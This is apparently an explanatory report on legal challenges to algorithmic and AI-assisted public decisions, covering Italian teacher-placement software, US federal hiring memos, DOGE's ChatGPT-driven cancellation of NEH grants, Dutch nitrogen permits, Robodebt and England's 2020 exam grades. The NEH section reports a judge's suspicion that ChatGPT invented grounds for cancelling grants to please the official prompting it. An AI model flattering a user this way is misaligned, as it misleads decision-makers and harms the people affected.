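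In Houston, SAS could keep its formula secret, but the school district had to stop relying on it. The Italian rulings put disclosure ahead of secrecy, though they did not make the code public. Marongiu explains that only people with a direct and current interest in an algorithm can ask to see it, and that copyright and trade secrets still protect it from everyone else. The practical difference between Houston and Italy may be small, since in both places a public body that buys a secret formula risks being unable to use it.

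A value-added model could meet much of this standard if the state published its code and let teachers check the data. It would be harder for a language model's rating of someone's impact to meet it. An agency can disclose the instructions it typed, but those instructions aren't the rule that gave a file a 7 instead of a 5. Marongiu doubts that software that learns from data can count as a legal rule, because its programmers can't foresee its answers and officials can't reconstruct its reasoning. He expects such systems to support officials in assigning teachers, but not to replace those officials for now.

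In August 2017 the Consiglio di Stato ordered the ministry to look again for suitable local posts for the Bari teachers, without leaving the search to the computer. The ministry corrected the assignments in August 2018, almost three years after the original offers. It was able to find the teachers posts nearby, which supported their claim that the first assignments had been wrong.

Lower courts have since applied the same reasoning. In Tribunale di Bari's *Sentenza del 30.05.2023, n. 1565* (2023), a case about a teacher's transfer, the judge held that the ministry had to show that its AI system had actually applied lawful criteria. Entrusting the data to the system did not by itself make the procedure lawful.

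### The substitute teachers whom the software skipped

Italy fills many teaching posts each year with substitutes from provincial rankings. Until 2022 officials summoned candidates, who could attend in person, send a representative or accept in advance online. Candidates who had not yet received an offer could compete for posts that opened later. In May 2022 a ministerial order moved the whole procedure into software. Teachers listed up to 150 choices of schools and types of contract they would accept. The program filled vacancies in several rounds as they arose.

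The problem arose in the later rounds. Suppose that in September the only vacancy is at school X. The teacher ranked 10th has listed only school Y, so the program passes over her and gives X to the teacher ranked 11th. In October a post opens at Y. The ministry's program continued from the last person it had appointed, so Y would go to someone ranked 12th or lower. If the program had started again from the top of the ranking, the 10th teacher would have got the post. Instead she would get nothing for the rest of the year, although she had never turned down an offer.

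Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza n. 1463/2023* (2023) concerns a maths and science teacher who had 123 points and ranked 259th. Her first-choice post was unavailable in the September round because the ministry had reserved it for the winner of a competition, but she taught at that school on a temporary contract. The competition ran late, and the ministry released the post in December. The program gave it to a teacher with 54 points who ranked 2,039th.

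The judge awarded her about €21,100 in lost pay and related sums, plus 12 ranking points, the number a substitute earns for each year of service. A teacher whom the program wrongly skips one year misses those points and starts the next year further behind, so she can continue to lose jobs even after the ministry has fixed the software.

The ministry did not contest the facts or the sums, so the ruling is weaker evidence about the software than the gap in points suggests. Rivellini (2023) notes that the court found a gross error by the algorithm but left open what kind of liability the ministry had for it.

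In other cases the ministry did defend itself, arguing that its order required this result, not that the program had malfunctioned. It said that a teacher who had not listed every available post had in effect withdrawn for the year, and that reopening the ranking in each round would set off chains of reassignments and paralyse the start of the school year. The dispute was about whether the rule was lawful. If the order did require this result, the program was doing what the ministry wanted, and checking the code for bugs would have found nothing wrong.

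### Which court, and which reading of the rule

It was also unclear which court should hear such a complaint. In May 2023 the Lazio administrative court declined to hear a substitute teacher's challenge to the algorithm. It held in decision 8384 that the ministry was acting like a private employer when it assigned substitutes, not exercising public authority, so the case belonged in the ordinary courts.

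Marongiu thinks this can be reconciled with the earlier rulings, because challenges to the whole system go to the administrative courts and claims to a particular place in a ranking go to the ordinary courts. In either case, the software remains a legal act that judges can fully review. But the two court systems may judge the same software and disagree about it.

The ordinary courts disagreed. According to the Corte di Cassazione's *Sentenza n. 18156/2026* (2026), judges in Turin and Catanzaro had found the skipping unlawful, while judges in Venice, Asti and Messina and at Rome's court of appeal had found it reasonable. The appeal court in L'Aquila leaned towards the ministry, but asked the Corte di Cassazione (Court of Cassation), the highest ordinary court, to settle the question.

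The Corte di Cassazione ruled against the ministry in June 2026. The order said that teachers gave up only the preferences they had not expressed, and the court read this literally. A teacher who left school X off her list could not later complain that X had gone to someone ranked below her, but she had not given up school Y, which she had listed. Serra (2026), in *Sulle conseguenze della mancata indicazione dell’aspirante alla supplenza di una o più*, reports that the judges also found the ministry's reading unreasonable and contrary to the principle of merit, because it imposed a loss that didn't match anything the teacher had done and went further than an orderly procedure required.

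By then the ministry had changed its approach. In December 2025 the national advisory council on schools welcomed a draft order that let teachers without a post take part in later rounds (CSPI, 2025). UIL Scuola's *GPS 2026 28 FAQ* (2026), a guide by a teachers' union, explains that under the new rules the ministry goes through the ranking again when a post becomes free, giving priority to teachers without one.

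The courts took almost four years to settle how one sentence of the 2022 order should work, and in the meantime the ministry repeated the mechanism in later orders. An official who misreads a rule usually affects only the cases they handle, but a misreading in national software affects every province at once and continues until someone changes the program. The teachers could at least point to the text of the order and to the lower-ranked people who had taken their posts, while someone whom an agency passes over because of an estimated impact might have neither kind of evidence.

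### AI in American federal hiring

The US government has taken a different approach, in which AI prepares material and officials are supposed to decide. In 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, created a category of "high-impact" AI that needs extra safeguards, including testing before use, an assessment of the likely effects and monitoring for harm. AI belongs in the category if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with binding or significant effects, for example on access to a job. AI used for hiring, promotion, performance management or dismissal counts as high-impact unless the agency shows otherwise.

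*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) is the August memo in which OPM urged agencies to use more AI. In it, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. The memo applies this argument to the main stages of hiring.

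| Stage | What AI may do without counting as high-impact | What an official must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the vacancy | Draft job descriptions, requirements and interview questions | Check them against the real duties of the job, revise and adopt them |
| Screening applicants | Find and summarise evidence that they meet the requirements | Review the whole application and justify the decision from it |
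| Scoring and ranking | Score applicants against a plan the agency has adopted | Confirm that each score follows from the plan and the applicant's own answers |
| Checking the file before an offer | Point out missing documents and inconsistencies | Verify any problem that could exclude the candidate, and decide whether the offer goes ahead |

An official's signature alone doesn't keep a use of AI from counting as high-impact. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal", and says that agencies must treat a use as high-impact if officials in practice ratify AI outputs without checking the record. The same probably applies to scores that nobody can trace back to the plan and the applicant's answers. A chatbot's unexplained grade for a candidate's likely impact would therefore almost certainly count as high-impact. An agency could still use it, because high-impact uses require safeguards but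 aren't banned, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the safeguards.

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wants agencies to hire faster. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes that hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. He also writes that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. He gives the example of software that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official, who then considers the whole application.

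Saving officials' time conflicts with having them review each application properly. Suppose an agency has 1,000 applications, and an official needs 10 minutes to read each one properly or 2 minutes to read an AI summary of it. Reading all the applications takes about 167 hours, and reading only the summaries takes about 33. An agency that saves most of that time is probably not doing the review that exempts it from the safeguards. Highlighting might make a proper reading somewhat faster, but officials save the most time when they don't read the applications themselves.

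Costantino's *Public Officials and the Design of Algorithms* describes the same danger in Italy. Software may in substance make a decision that an official formally takes but cannot understand or correct.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026) that the guidance was generally a positive step because its instructions were clear. But he objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact, and called the treatment of applicant evaluations the "most striking example". His criticism is fair, because a summary that leaves out a relevant job can cause an application to fail even if a conscientious official makes the decision. Testing a tool before use is one of the better ways to find out how often that happens.

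Either way, agencies must show that their selection methods relate to the job, apply veterans' preference correctly, accommodate disabled applicants, keep records that others can audit and preserve existing ways to have a rejection reconsidered. For screening, Kupor also expects them to check samples of the AI's work for accuracy. But each agency decides whether its use of AI is high-impact, and the memo states that it gives applicants no rights they could enforce in court.

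A few weeks earlier, in July 2026, OPM had removed all references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its regulations. This older safeguard told employers how to check whether a test screens out some groups, such as racial groups, more than others. The Justice Department had concluded that the guidelines were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. Agencies may still look for such patterns in their hiring data, and the August memo lists this as an acceptable use of AI.

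The memo also relies on agencies knowing what their software does, and they haven't always known. Just Security reported earlier that the Army, the Space Force and the intelligence agencies were among the federal bodies that had bought algorithmic hiring tools. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs first said they had not used the AI parts of a product called Paradox. After seeing the contracts, a spokesperson said the department had used Paradox only during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Air Force said it used another product, HireVue, to coordinate interviews, so a purchase doesn't show that an algorithm scored anyone.

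### AI interviews for the Tech Force

In September 2026 the federal government was about to let AI conduct some job interviews, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. The pilot scheme covers the Tech Force, which recruits technology specialists from the private sector for two-year government posts. AI agents on a platform called CodeSignal ask applicants standardised questions, then record and summarise the answers for hiring managers to view and evaluate later.

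KTVZ, an Oregon news outlet, reported that when the programme began, OPM was to review applicants, test their technical skills and recommend the successful ones to agencies. The agencies would then hold the final interviews and decide whom to hire. If the work is still divided this way, the AI interview affects which applicants reach the agencies, but a person makes each appointment.

Asking everyone the same questions makes the answers easier to compare, and a recording lets a manager check whether the summary is accurate. But that check protects only the applicants whose recordings someone plays. If managers play only the recordings with promising summaries, the AI has in effect rejected everyone else, and under OPM's test the agency should treat the interviews as high-impact.

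## What happened when chatbots entered decisions to cut public grants and staff?

In the best-documented case of officials using a chatbot to make binding decisions in bulk, Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked ChatGPT which grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In early April 2025, he and other DOGE staff ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled against them on 7 May 2026, based on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. There is much less evidence that chatbots have decided who keeps a federal job.

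### From spreadsheet to termination letter

The NEH awards grants slowly and almost never terminates one. Outside experts review the applications, staff make recommendations, a council made up mostly of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, in which recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

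In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to DEI and related themes as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither man had experience of government or of awarding grants. By then Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

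Fox next used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cut among those that the staff had rated not applicable. His prompt asked whether each grant's short description related "at all" to DEI, which he did not define, and required a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications or look at the projects' websites.

The words "at all" set a very low bar, since most work in the humanities has something to do with culture or identity. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also answered yes for a museum of ornamental metalwork and for an edition of ancient Roman laws.

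McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please him. That's possible, but her only evidence was how poor the reasons were, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no, as it did for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. The question's wording alone could explain most of the strange answers, because it left a term undefined and allowed any connection to count.

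Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's ratings and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE also added a grant for Holocaust education at Seton Hall University, a Catholic institution, although McDonald thought it was neither DEI nor wasteful.

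DOGE staff wrote the termination letters and typed McDonald's name at the bottom, and Fox sent them from an email account outside the agency. Late on 3 April, Fox reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out that night. The letters were nearly identical. In one version, DOGE told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and materially failed to comply with their terms, but did not name any term they had broken or mention DEI. These grantees knew less about the reasons for the decision than Houston teachers with low scores, who knew what had counted against them.

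### How much ChatGPT's labels decided

A "yes" seems to have been enough to end a grant, because Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep. But DOGE also appears to have cancelled about nine in ten of the grants that got a "no". It put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and had marked 1,057 as DEI, so roughly 420 of those it cancelled must have lacked that mark. It spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with a "clean slate".

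It is therefore hard to say how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. NEH staff had flagged some of the marked grants themselves, and many of those that only ChatGPT flagged might have been among the nine in ten. Officials who wanted to cancel nearly everything may have found the chatbot useful mainly for quickly filling in the column of reasons.

Beyond ChatGPT's labels, nobody at DOGE estimated what the projects would achieve. William Goldstein, for example, was writing a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer, and had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant when DOGE ended it. To estimate what the last $10,000 would achieve, an official would have had to consider whether Goldstein would finish the book without it and what else the money could pay for. The government told the court that it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste, but McMahon found no evidence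 that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects before choosing which to end.

The case also concerned grants, not public posts, though for some scholars the practical difference was small. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, said she had to take leave from her teaching job as a condition of her grant. DOGE then ended the grant partway through the year.

### Three grounds for the ruling

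The first ground was that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants. Congress gave authority over them to the NEH's chair, and the president's orders allowed DOGE only to advise agency heads. The government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and similar ones had not. McMahon concluded from his email and from Fox's control of the lists that DOGE had made the decisions, and she called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". The letters can still mislead people about who decided. The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry on the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes McDonald as having cancelled the grants based on information from his subordinates.

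The second ground was freedom of speech. Under the First Amendment, the US government can choose its own message, but when it funds private people to express their views, it generally can't favour some views over others. NEH grantees speak for themselves. They keep the copyright in their work, and the agency has them state that their views aren't necessarily its own.

The government argued that it did not have to subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that Congress may limit what a programme pays for. But Congress had told the NEH to support work on the cultures of minority and tribal communities, among others, so DOGE was penalising subjects that the law encouraged. She held that ending grants over a perceived link to DEI was viewpoint discrimination, and that ending the others because Biden's administration had awarded them was discrimination based on political association.

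For this purpose, it did not matter whether ChatGPT's labels were correct, so mistakes in them did not help the government, and the plaintiffs did not have to go through more than 1,000 grants to prove them. DOGE had ended the grant for the Boston Pops recordings because it thought they were connected to DEI, even though they had no sensible connection to it.

The third ground was equal protection, which requires a very strong justification when the government classifies by race or religion, and a strong one when it classifies by sex. Several of Fox's search terms named minority groups, and in hundreds of cases ChatGPT's explanation relied only on such a characteristic. ChatGPT labelled a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed under oath, saying the film was "focused on a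 singular race". McMahon held that the terminations would fail even the most lenient test, because the race of a project's subjects is not evidence of its merit or cost.

The equal protection ground may be easier to challenge than McMahon allowed. Equal protection normally concerns how the government treats people, but Fox sorted projects by subject, regardless of the scholar's race or sex. McMahon treated classifying subjects as classifying people and said little about the difference.

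The plaintiffs had also argued that it was arbitrary to cancel grants in bulk without considering each one. That claim came closest to addressing whether an agency may sort grants with a one-line prompt. McMahon did not decide the claim, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it. Her ruling therefore doesn't forbid agencies from using chatbots to sort grants.

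### Whose decision a chatbot's answer is

In its defence, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step" that helped him find what in a description might relate to DEI.

McMahon rejected this argument. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, chosen the criterion and then adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. Fox also admitted that he had done nothing to keep ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software. She held that the Constitution treats AI-generated classifications as the government's own when the government adopts them in its official actions.

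She might have faced a harder question if Fox had checked the answers and rejected many of them, because the government could then have argued that the remaining decisions reflected his judgement. But he testified that he agreed with several of the worst explanations, so a more careful review by him might not have changed much.

### How the chatbot came to light

Grantees could not have learned from their letters that ChatGPT had been used, and McDonald did not know either. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

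The plaintiffs waited months for the documents. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government insisted it did not have to look beyond its original record and allegedly refused to search DOGE's files. It later claimed that some of the documents were privileged. In February 2026, Judge McMahon wrote on one of the plaintiffs' motions, "Produce the documents now."

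Some evidence was gone by then. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked the court to penalise the government for the loss. McMahon refused, because the plaintiffs had already won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

The plaintiffs included three national scholarly associations with the resources for a year of litigation. A dismissed employee who received a similar letter but had no organisation to pay for a lawsuit would probably never find out that a chatbot had been involved.

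### What the grantees won, and the appeal

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters, notify every affected grantee and stop acting on the mass termination, but she did not order it to pay anyone. Claims for money owed under a federal contract generally belong in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims, so a scholar who won this case could still have to sue there for the grant money.

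One of the government's best arguments for an appeal is that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some challenges to cancelled grants were contract disputes and should be heard there. Judge McMahon found her case different because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, not on their grant agreements, but a higher court may disagree.

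The free speech ground is also contested. McMahon relied on a 2025 decision in which the appeals court for the western states found that the government had probably aimed to suppress views favourable to DEI. But Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges of the appeals court in Chicago, in questions at a hearing rather than in a ruling, seemed sceptical that similar cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants were viewpoint discrimination.

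The Clearinghouse's history lists one appeal, which the scholarly associations brought in August 2025 after McMahon dismissed some of their claims. The history was written before the May ruling, so it doesn't show whether the government has appealed that ruling. The ruling doesn't bind other courts because it is a district court's decision.

### What would apply to dismissals

The part of the ruling about ChatGPT would apply most directly to dismissals. An agency that gives a chatbot its staff files and acts on the answers can't blame the chatbot, whether the answers are labels or grades for impact.

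The reasoning about legal power would apply only in some cases. At the NEH, people with no authority over grants took the decision away from the person who had it. If a manager with the power to dismiss staff adopts a chatbot's list, the right person has formally made the decision, however carelessly. But McMahon considered who drew up the NEH list and whether objections changed anything, not just who signed. An employee could use similar evidence to show that a manager had merely signed someone else's list.

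Equal protection also covers public employees, and the objection that the government was sorting subjects rather than people would no longer apply, because an agency that dismisses staff is sorting people. Discrimination could be harder to prove, though. Fox's prompt made ChatGPT write a reason beside each answer, and those reasons became evidence against the government. A grade of 4 out of 10 with no explanation doesn't provide that evidence. Even if one racial group received lower grades on average, an employee would generally have to show that the agency intended to discriminate.

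The free speech ground would apply least well, because much of it depended on NEH grants paying for private expression. The Constitution generally lets public employers control what employees say as part of their jobs, but it gives employees more protection against being punished for their politics. Two of the Supreme Court cases that McMahon used came from public employment. One concerned a Texas college teacher who had criticised his employers, and the other a New Jersey police officer whose superiors demoted him because they wrongly believed he supported a candidate for mayor. A chatbot that marked down staff for seeming to oppose the government could therefore cause the same legal trouble, even if it had misjudged them.

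None of the three grounds would help an employee whose only complaint is that an impact estimate is inaccurate. The Houston ruling on due process is more relevant to that complaint, provided the employee has a protected interest in the job.

### The five-accomplishments email

Federal employees had reason to worry about such a system in February 2025. OPM, the federal personnel agency, emailed them asking each to reply with about five things they had accomplished in the past week. Elon Musk, then the public face of DOGE, wrote on social media that he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation. OPM soon told agencies that replying was voluntary.

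NBC News then reported, citing unnamed sources, that a language model would read the replies and judge whether each person's job was essential. Musk denied it. The email and his threat are matters of record, but the report of a plan to use a language model rests on NBC's sources. Even if they were right about the plan, their account doesn't show that a model judged any replies or that anyone lost a job as a result.

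WIRED, a technology magazine, documented that DOGE used a language model on federal employees' replies to a different email. That email, sent in January 2025, offered employees the chance to resign and stay on the payroll for several months. DOGE sorted the replies with a model made by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Deciding whether a reply accepts an offer is a labelling task, and anyone can check the label by reading the reply. WIRED's report shows that DOGE could process staff emails in bulk, which makes NBC's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

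If the plan was real, it would have come closer to an impact estimate than anything DOGE did at the NEH, because whether a job is essential depends on how much worse off the public would be without it. Five lines about one week are very weak evidence of that. A dam inspector might truthfully report that she inspected three dams and found nothing wrong, but the value of her post depends on the rare week when she does find something, and on what would happen if nobody were looking.

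The question also conflates an employee's performance with the need for the position, although people can do essential jobs badly and unnecessary jobs well. A list from a bad week might be a reason to look at the employee's performance, but it is weak evidence about whether to abolish the position.

Musk's threat to treat silence as resignation was a fixed rule that required no AI. It was probably more dangerous for staff in the short term, since someone on leave or in hospital could have broken it without knowing. It would also have been hard to defend, because a resignation is supposed to be the employee's own choice.

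### The lawsuit against Meta

Private employers face similar complaints. In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that 26 Meta employees had sued the company over layoffs in which AI had allegedly played a part. A complaint gives only one side's account, so the lawsuit doesn't establish how Meta chose whom to dismiss or how much AI affected the choice.

Even if the employees can prove their account, they can't use most of the arguments that succeeded against the NEH and the Houston school district. The constitutional guarantees of free speech, equal protection and due process restrict governments, not private companies. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without a good reason. They have to rely on their contracts and on statutes, such as those that ban discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. A company can generally dismiss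 someone because of an inaccurate AI score, unless the score is a means of discriminating or of breaking some other specific rule.

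## Where else has a calculated estimate fixed people's legal position?

Governments have also used calculated figures to settle farm permits, benefit debts, exam grades and visas. Only the Dutch farm permit figure is an impact estimate. The others estimate someone's past income or predict what an examiner or visa officer would have decided, but they affected far more people than Houston's teacher scores did.

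### Dutch nitrogen permits

Manure, traffic and industry release nitrogen compounds, which drift through the air and settle on land. On heaths and bogs, they fertilise grasses that crowd out rarer plants. Under European Union law, an authority may approve a project that could harm a protected nature site only if it is certain the project won't. When the Netherlands started a national nitrogen programme in 2015, 118 of its 162 protected sites already received too much nitrogen. A farmer who wanted more cows therefore had to know how much nitrogen they would add to those sites.

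Dutch authorities work this out with a program called AERIUS. The country's highest administrative court, the Raad van State (Council of State), described it in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a ruling on six farm permits. The applicant enters the planned sources of nitrogen, such as animals in a barn, and AERIUS calculates how much will land at fixed points inside the protected sites. The result is in moles per hectare per year, and a mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams. The law required applicants and authorities to use this program, and the 2015 programme attached a consequence to each range of results:

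- Up to 0.05 moles, the project needed neither a permit nor a notification.
- Between 0.05 and 1 mole, the farmer usually only had to notify the authorities.
- Above 1 mole, the farmer needed a permit. The authority could grant it if the site had enough "development space" left, an allowance for extra nitrogen that the government had calculated in advance.

One of the six permits was for a new farm in Deurne with 300 dairy cows, 70 young cattle and 320 pigs. The farm would add at most 2.99 moles (42 grams) of nitrogen per hectare each year to a protected peat bog. Parts of another bog in the area already received between 1,300 and 1,600 moles.

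The 2.99 moles are an impact estimate because they are the difference between what reaches the bog with the farm and what would reach it without the farm. Instruments can measure the ammonia in the air, but they can't show which farm it came from.

AERIUS calculates how emissions spread, without comparing farms the way a value-added model compares teachers. Its estimates therefore tend to be wrong when someone enters the wrong emissions. For example, if the calculation assumes a working air scrubber, which removes ammonia from barn air, and the farmer has switched it off, the estimate is too low. Inspections in the province of North Brabant in 2011–12 found 59 per cent of farms breaking the rules on scrubbers.

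RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, concluded in an early evaluation that AERIUS calculates the nitrogen load correctly. The results agreed with RIVM's other models and matched measured concentrations about as well as those models did. However, RIVM ran the system it was evaluating. Measurements of the total also can't confirm any one farm's share.

### The duty to publish choices, data and assumptions

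A local conservation group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, asked the court to annul the six permits. Among other things, it complained that outsiders could hardly find out what the programme's forecasts and calculations were based on. In May 2017 the Raad van State agreed that this was a danger. The judges wrote that if people face a "black box", they can't check how an authority reached its decision, and they go to court at a disadvantage.

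The court therefore ordered the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme, in full, in good time and without being asked. Outsiders had to be able to assess and dispute the material, or pay someone else to, and judges had to be able to use it to check whether a decision was lawful.

AERIUS was already far more open than Houston's software. Anyone could use it online, and 190 factsheets explained where its results came from. The judges still could not find some of the answers they looked for. The government expected nitrogen to keep falling until 2030, mostly because of existing policies, but the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000. The province said the forecast allowed for this, yet no document showed how.

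The government also described its assumption of 2.5 per cent economic growth as a safety margin. It never stated what growth it expected, so nobody could tell how large the margin was. The factsheets did not explain how AERIUS dealt with farmers who moved animals closer to the bogs.

Most of these questions concern what people decided before the program ran, so source code would not have answered them. The Dutch duty goes further here than the Italian rulings on teachers' posts, which gave access mainly to people with a direct interest. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026) counts the ruling among the leading Dutch cases on automated decisions.

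The programme itself failed for a different reason. The Raad van State had asked the EU's Court of Justice whether authorities could approve projects by counting on nitrogen cuts that had not happened yet. After the Court replied, the Raad van State ruled in May 2019 that authorities could not base permits on the programme because those cuts were too uncertain.

Farmers who had calculated a small impact and notified it, as the rules required, had no permit to rely on once the exemption was gone. Even a correct estimate gives no legal protection if the rule it relies on turns out to be unlawful. The authorities had received 3,103 notifications by the end of 2016 alone. In June 2026 the agriculture ministry was still promising these farmers a solution and had set aside €350 million for it, according to Ministerie van LVVN's *Weer ruimte voor boer, natuur en bouw* (2026).

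### How small an impact can count

AERIUS now counts any contribution of at least 0.005 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year (0.07 grams). According to VBK, a Dutch law firm, a project above that level needs a permit because the authority can't rule out harm in advance, and permits are hard to get. *Rekenkundige ondergrens stikstofdepositie* (2025), a legal opinion, reports that a government-appointed committee of experts said this very low threshold gives false certainty.

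The government wants AERIUS to round its results to whole moles, so that anything below 0.5 counts as zero. The argument is that no model can reliably trace such a small amount to one source. But if 50 projects each added 0.4 moles to the same bog, AERIUS would record zero for each of them, although together they would add 20 moles.

Backes and Petersen (2026), in *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid*, describe two ways a court could respond and write that nobody can predict which it will choose. The court could hold that an authority needn't count what science can't attribute to a project, or that the authority must be certain the project will do no harm and that ignoring the 20 moles makes it less certain. The proposed threshold rests on Petersen's own expert opinion, so he isn't neutral on the science, but the article only assumes that the threshold is sound and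 doesn't defend it.

VBK reports that the agriculture minister put the plan to the advisory division of the Raad van State (2025), which warned that it carried "no small risk" in court. In June 2026 the Ministerie van LVVN promised a legally sound threshold by the end of 2027, together with measures to cut nitrogen. Members of parliament Boomsma, Grinwis and colleagues (2026) proposed a motion to introduce the threshold before January 2027.

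### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency estimated some people's fortnightly earnings when it could have looked them up. People on unemployment and student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the agency pays them less when they earn more. The tax office has employers' figures for the whole year. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, software compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient didn't send other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from those averages.

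In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Mia works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns $2,000 in each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each, or $6,500 in total.

Mia's income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned $1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50. The software calculates that she should have received 13 × $50 = $650, and the agency demands the other $5,850, although she owes nothing.

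Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same every fortnight. But many people claim these benefits because their income has just stopped or keeps changing, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it was used on.

A mismatch between the two records was still a fair reason to ask questions. Staff had previously used it that way and could contact employers before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do the checking themselves and find payslips that were sometimes years old. The agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

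In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in five cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, but it continued the practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other recipients couldn't use them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

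In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement under which the government paid A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding and cancelling debts. The judge put the unlawful claims against some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about A$751 million.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. She also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

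### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled England's A-levels, the exams that most university places depend on. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would probably have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. It then used a statistical model to bring schools' grades into line with earlier years.

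For a large class, the model began with the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted the distribution of those grades if the new pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the pupils, without using the grades the teachers had suggested.

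Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for maths, and in past years 5 per cent of its maths candidates failed. If the new pupils' earlier results are similar, the model fails the pupil ranked last, even if that pupil would have passed comfortably. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade would also struggle to get it. The model could predict the school's totals correctly and still give individual pupils the wrong grades.

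Ofqual published the results on 13 August. About 39 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had suggested, and about 2 per cent were higher. Many of the lowered grades were probably closer to what students would have got in an exam, because teachers had been generous. If the teachers' suggestions had stood, 38 per cent of grades would have been A or A*, compared with 25 per cent the year before.

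But the corrections affected some schools more than others. Statistics are unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual kept the teachers' grades where a school had about five pupils or fewer in a subject, and gave those grades some weight in classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools, which educate most pupils.

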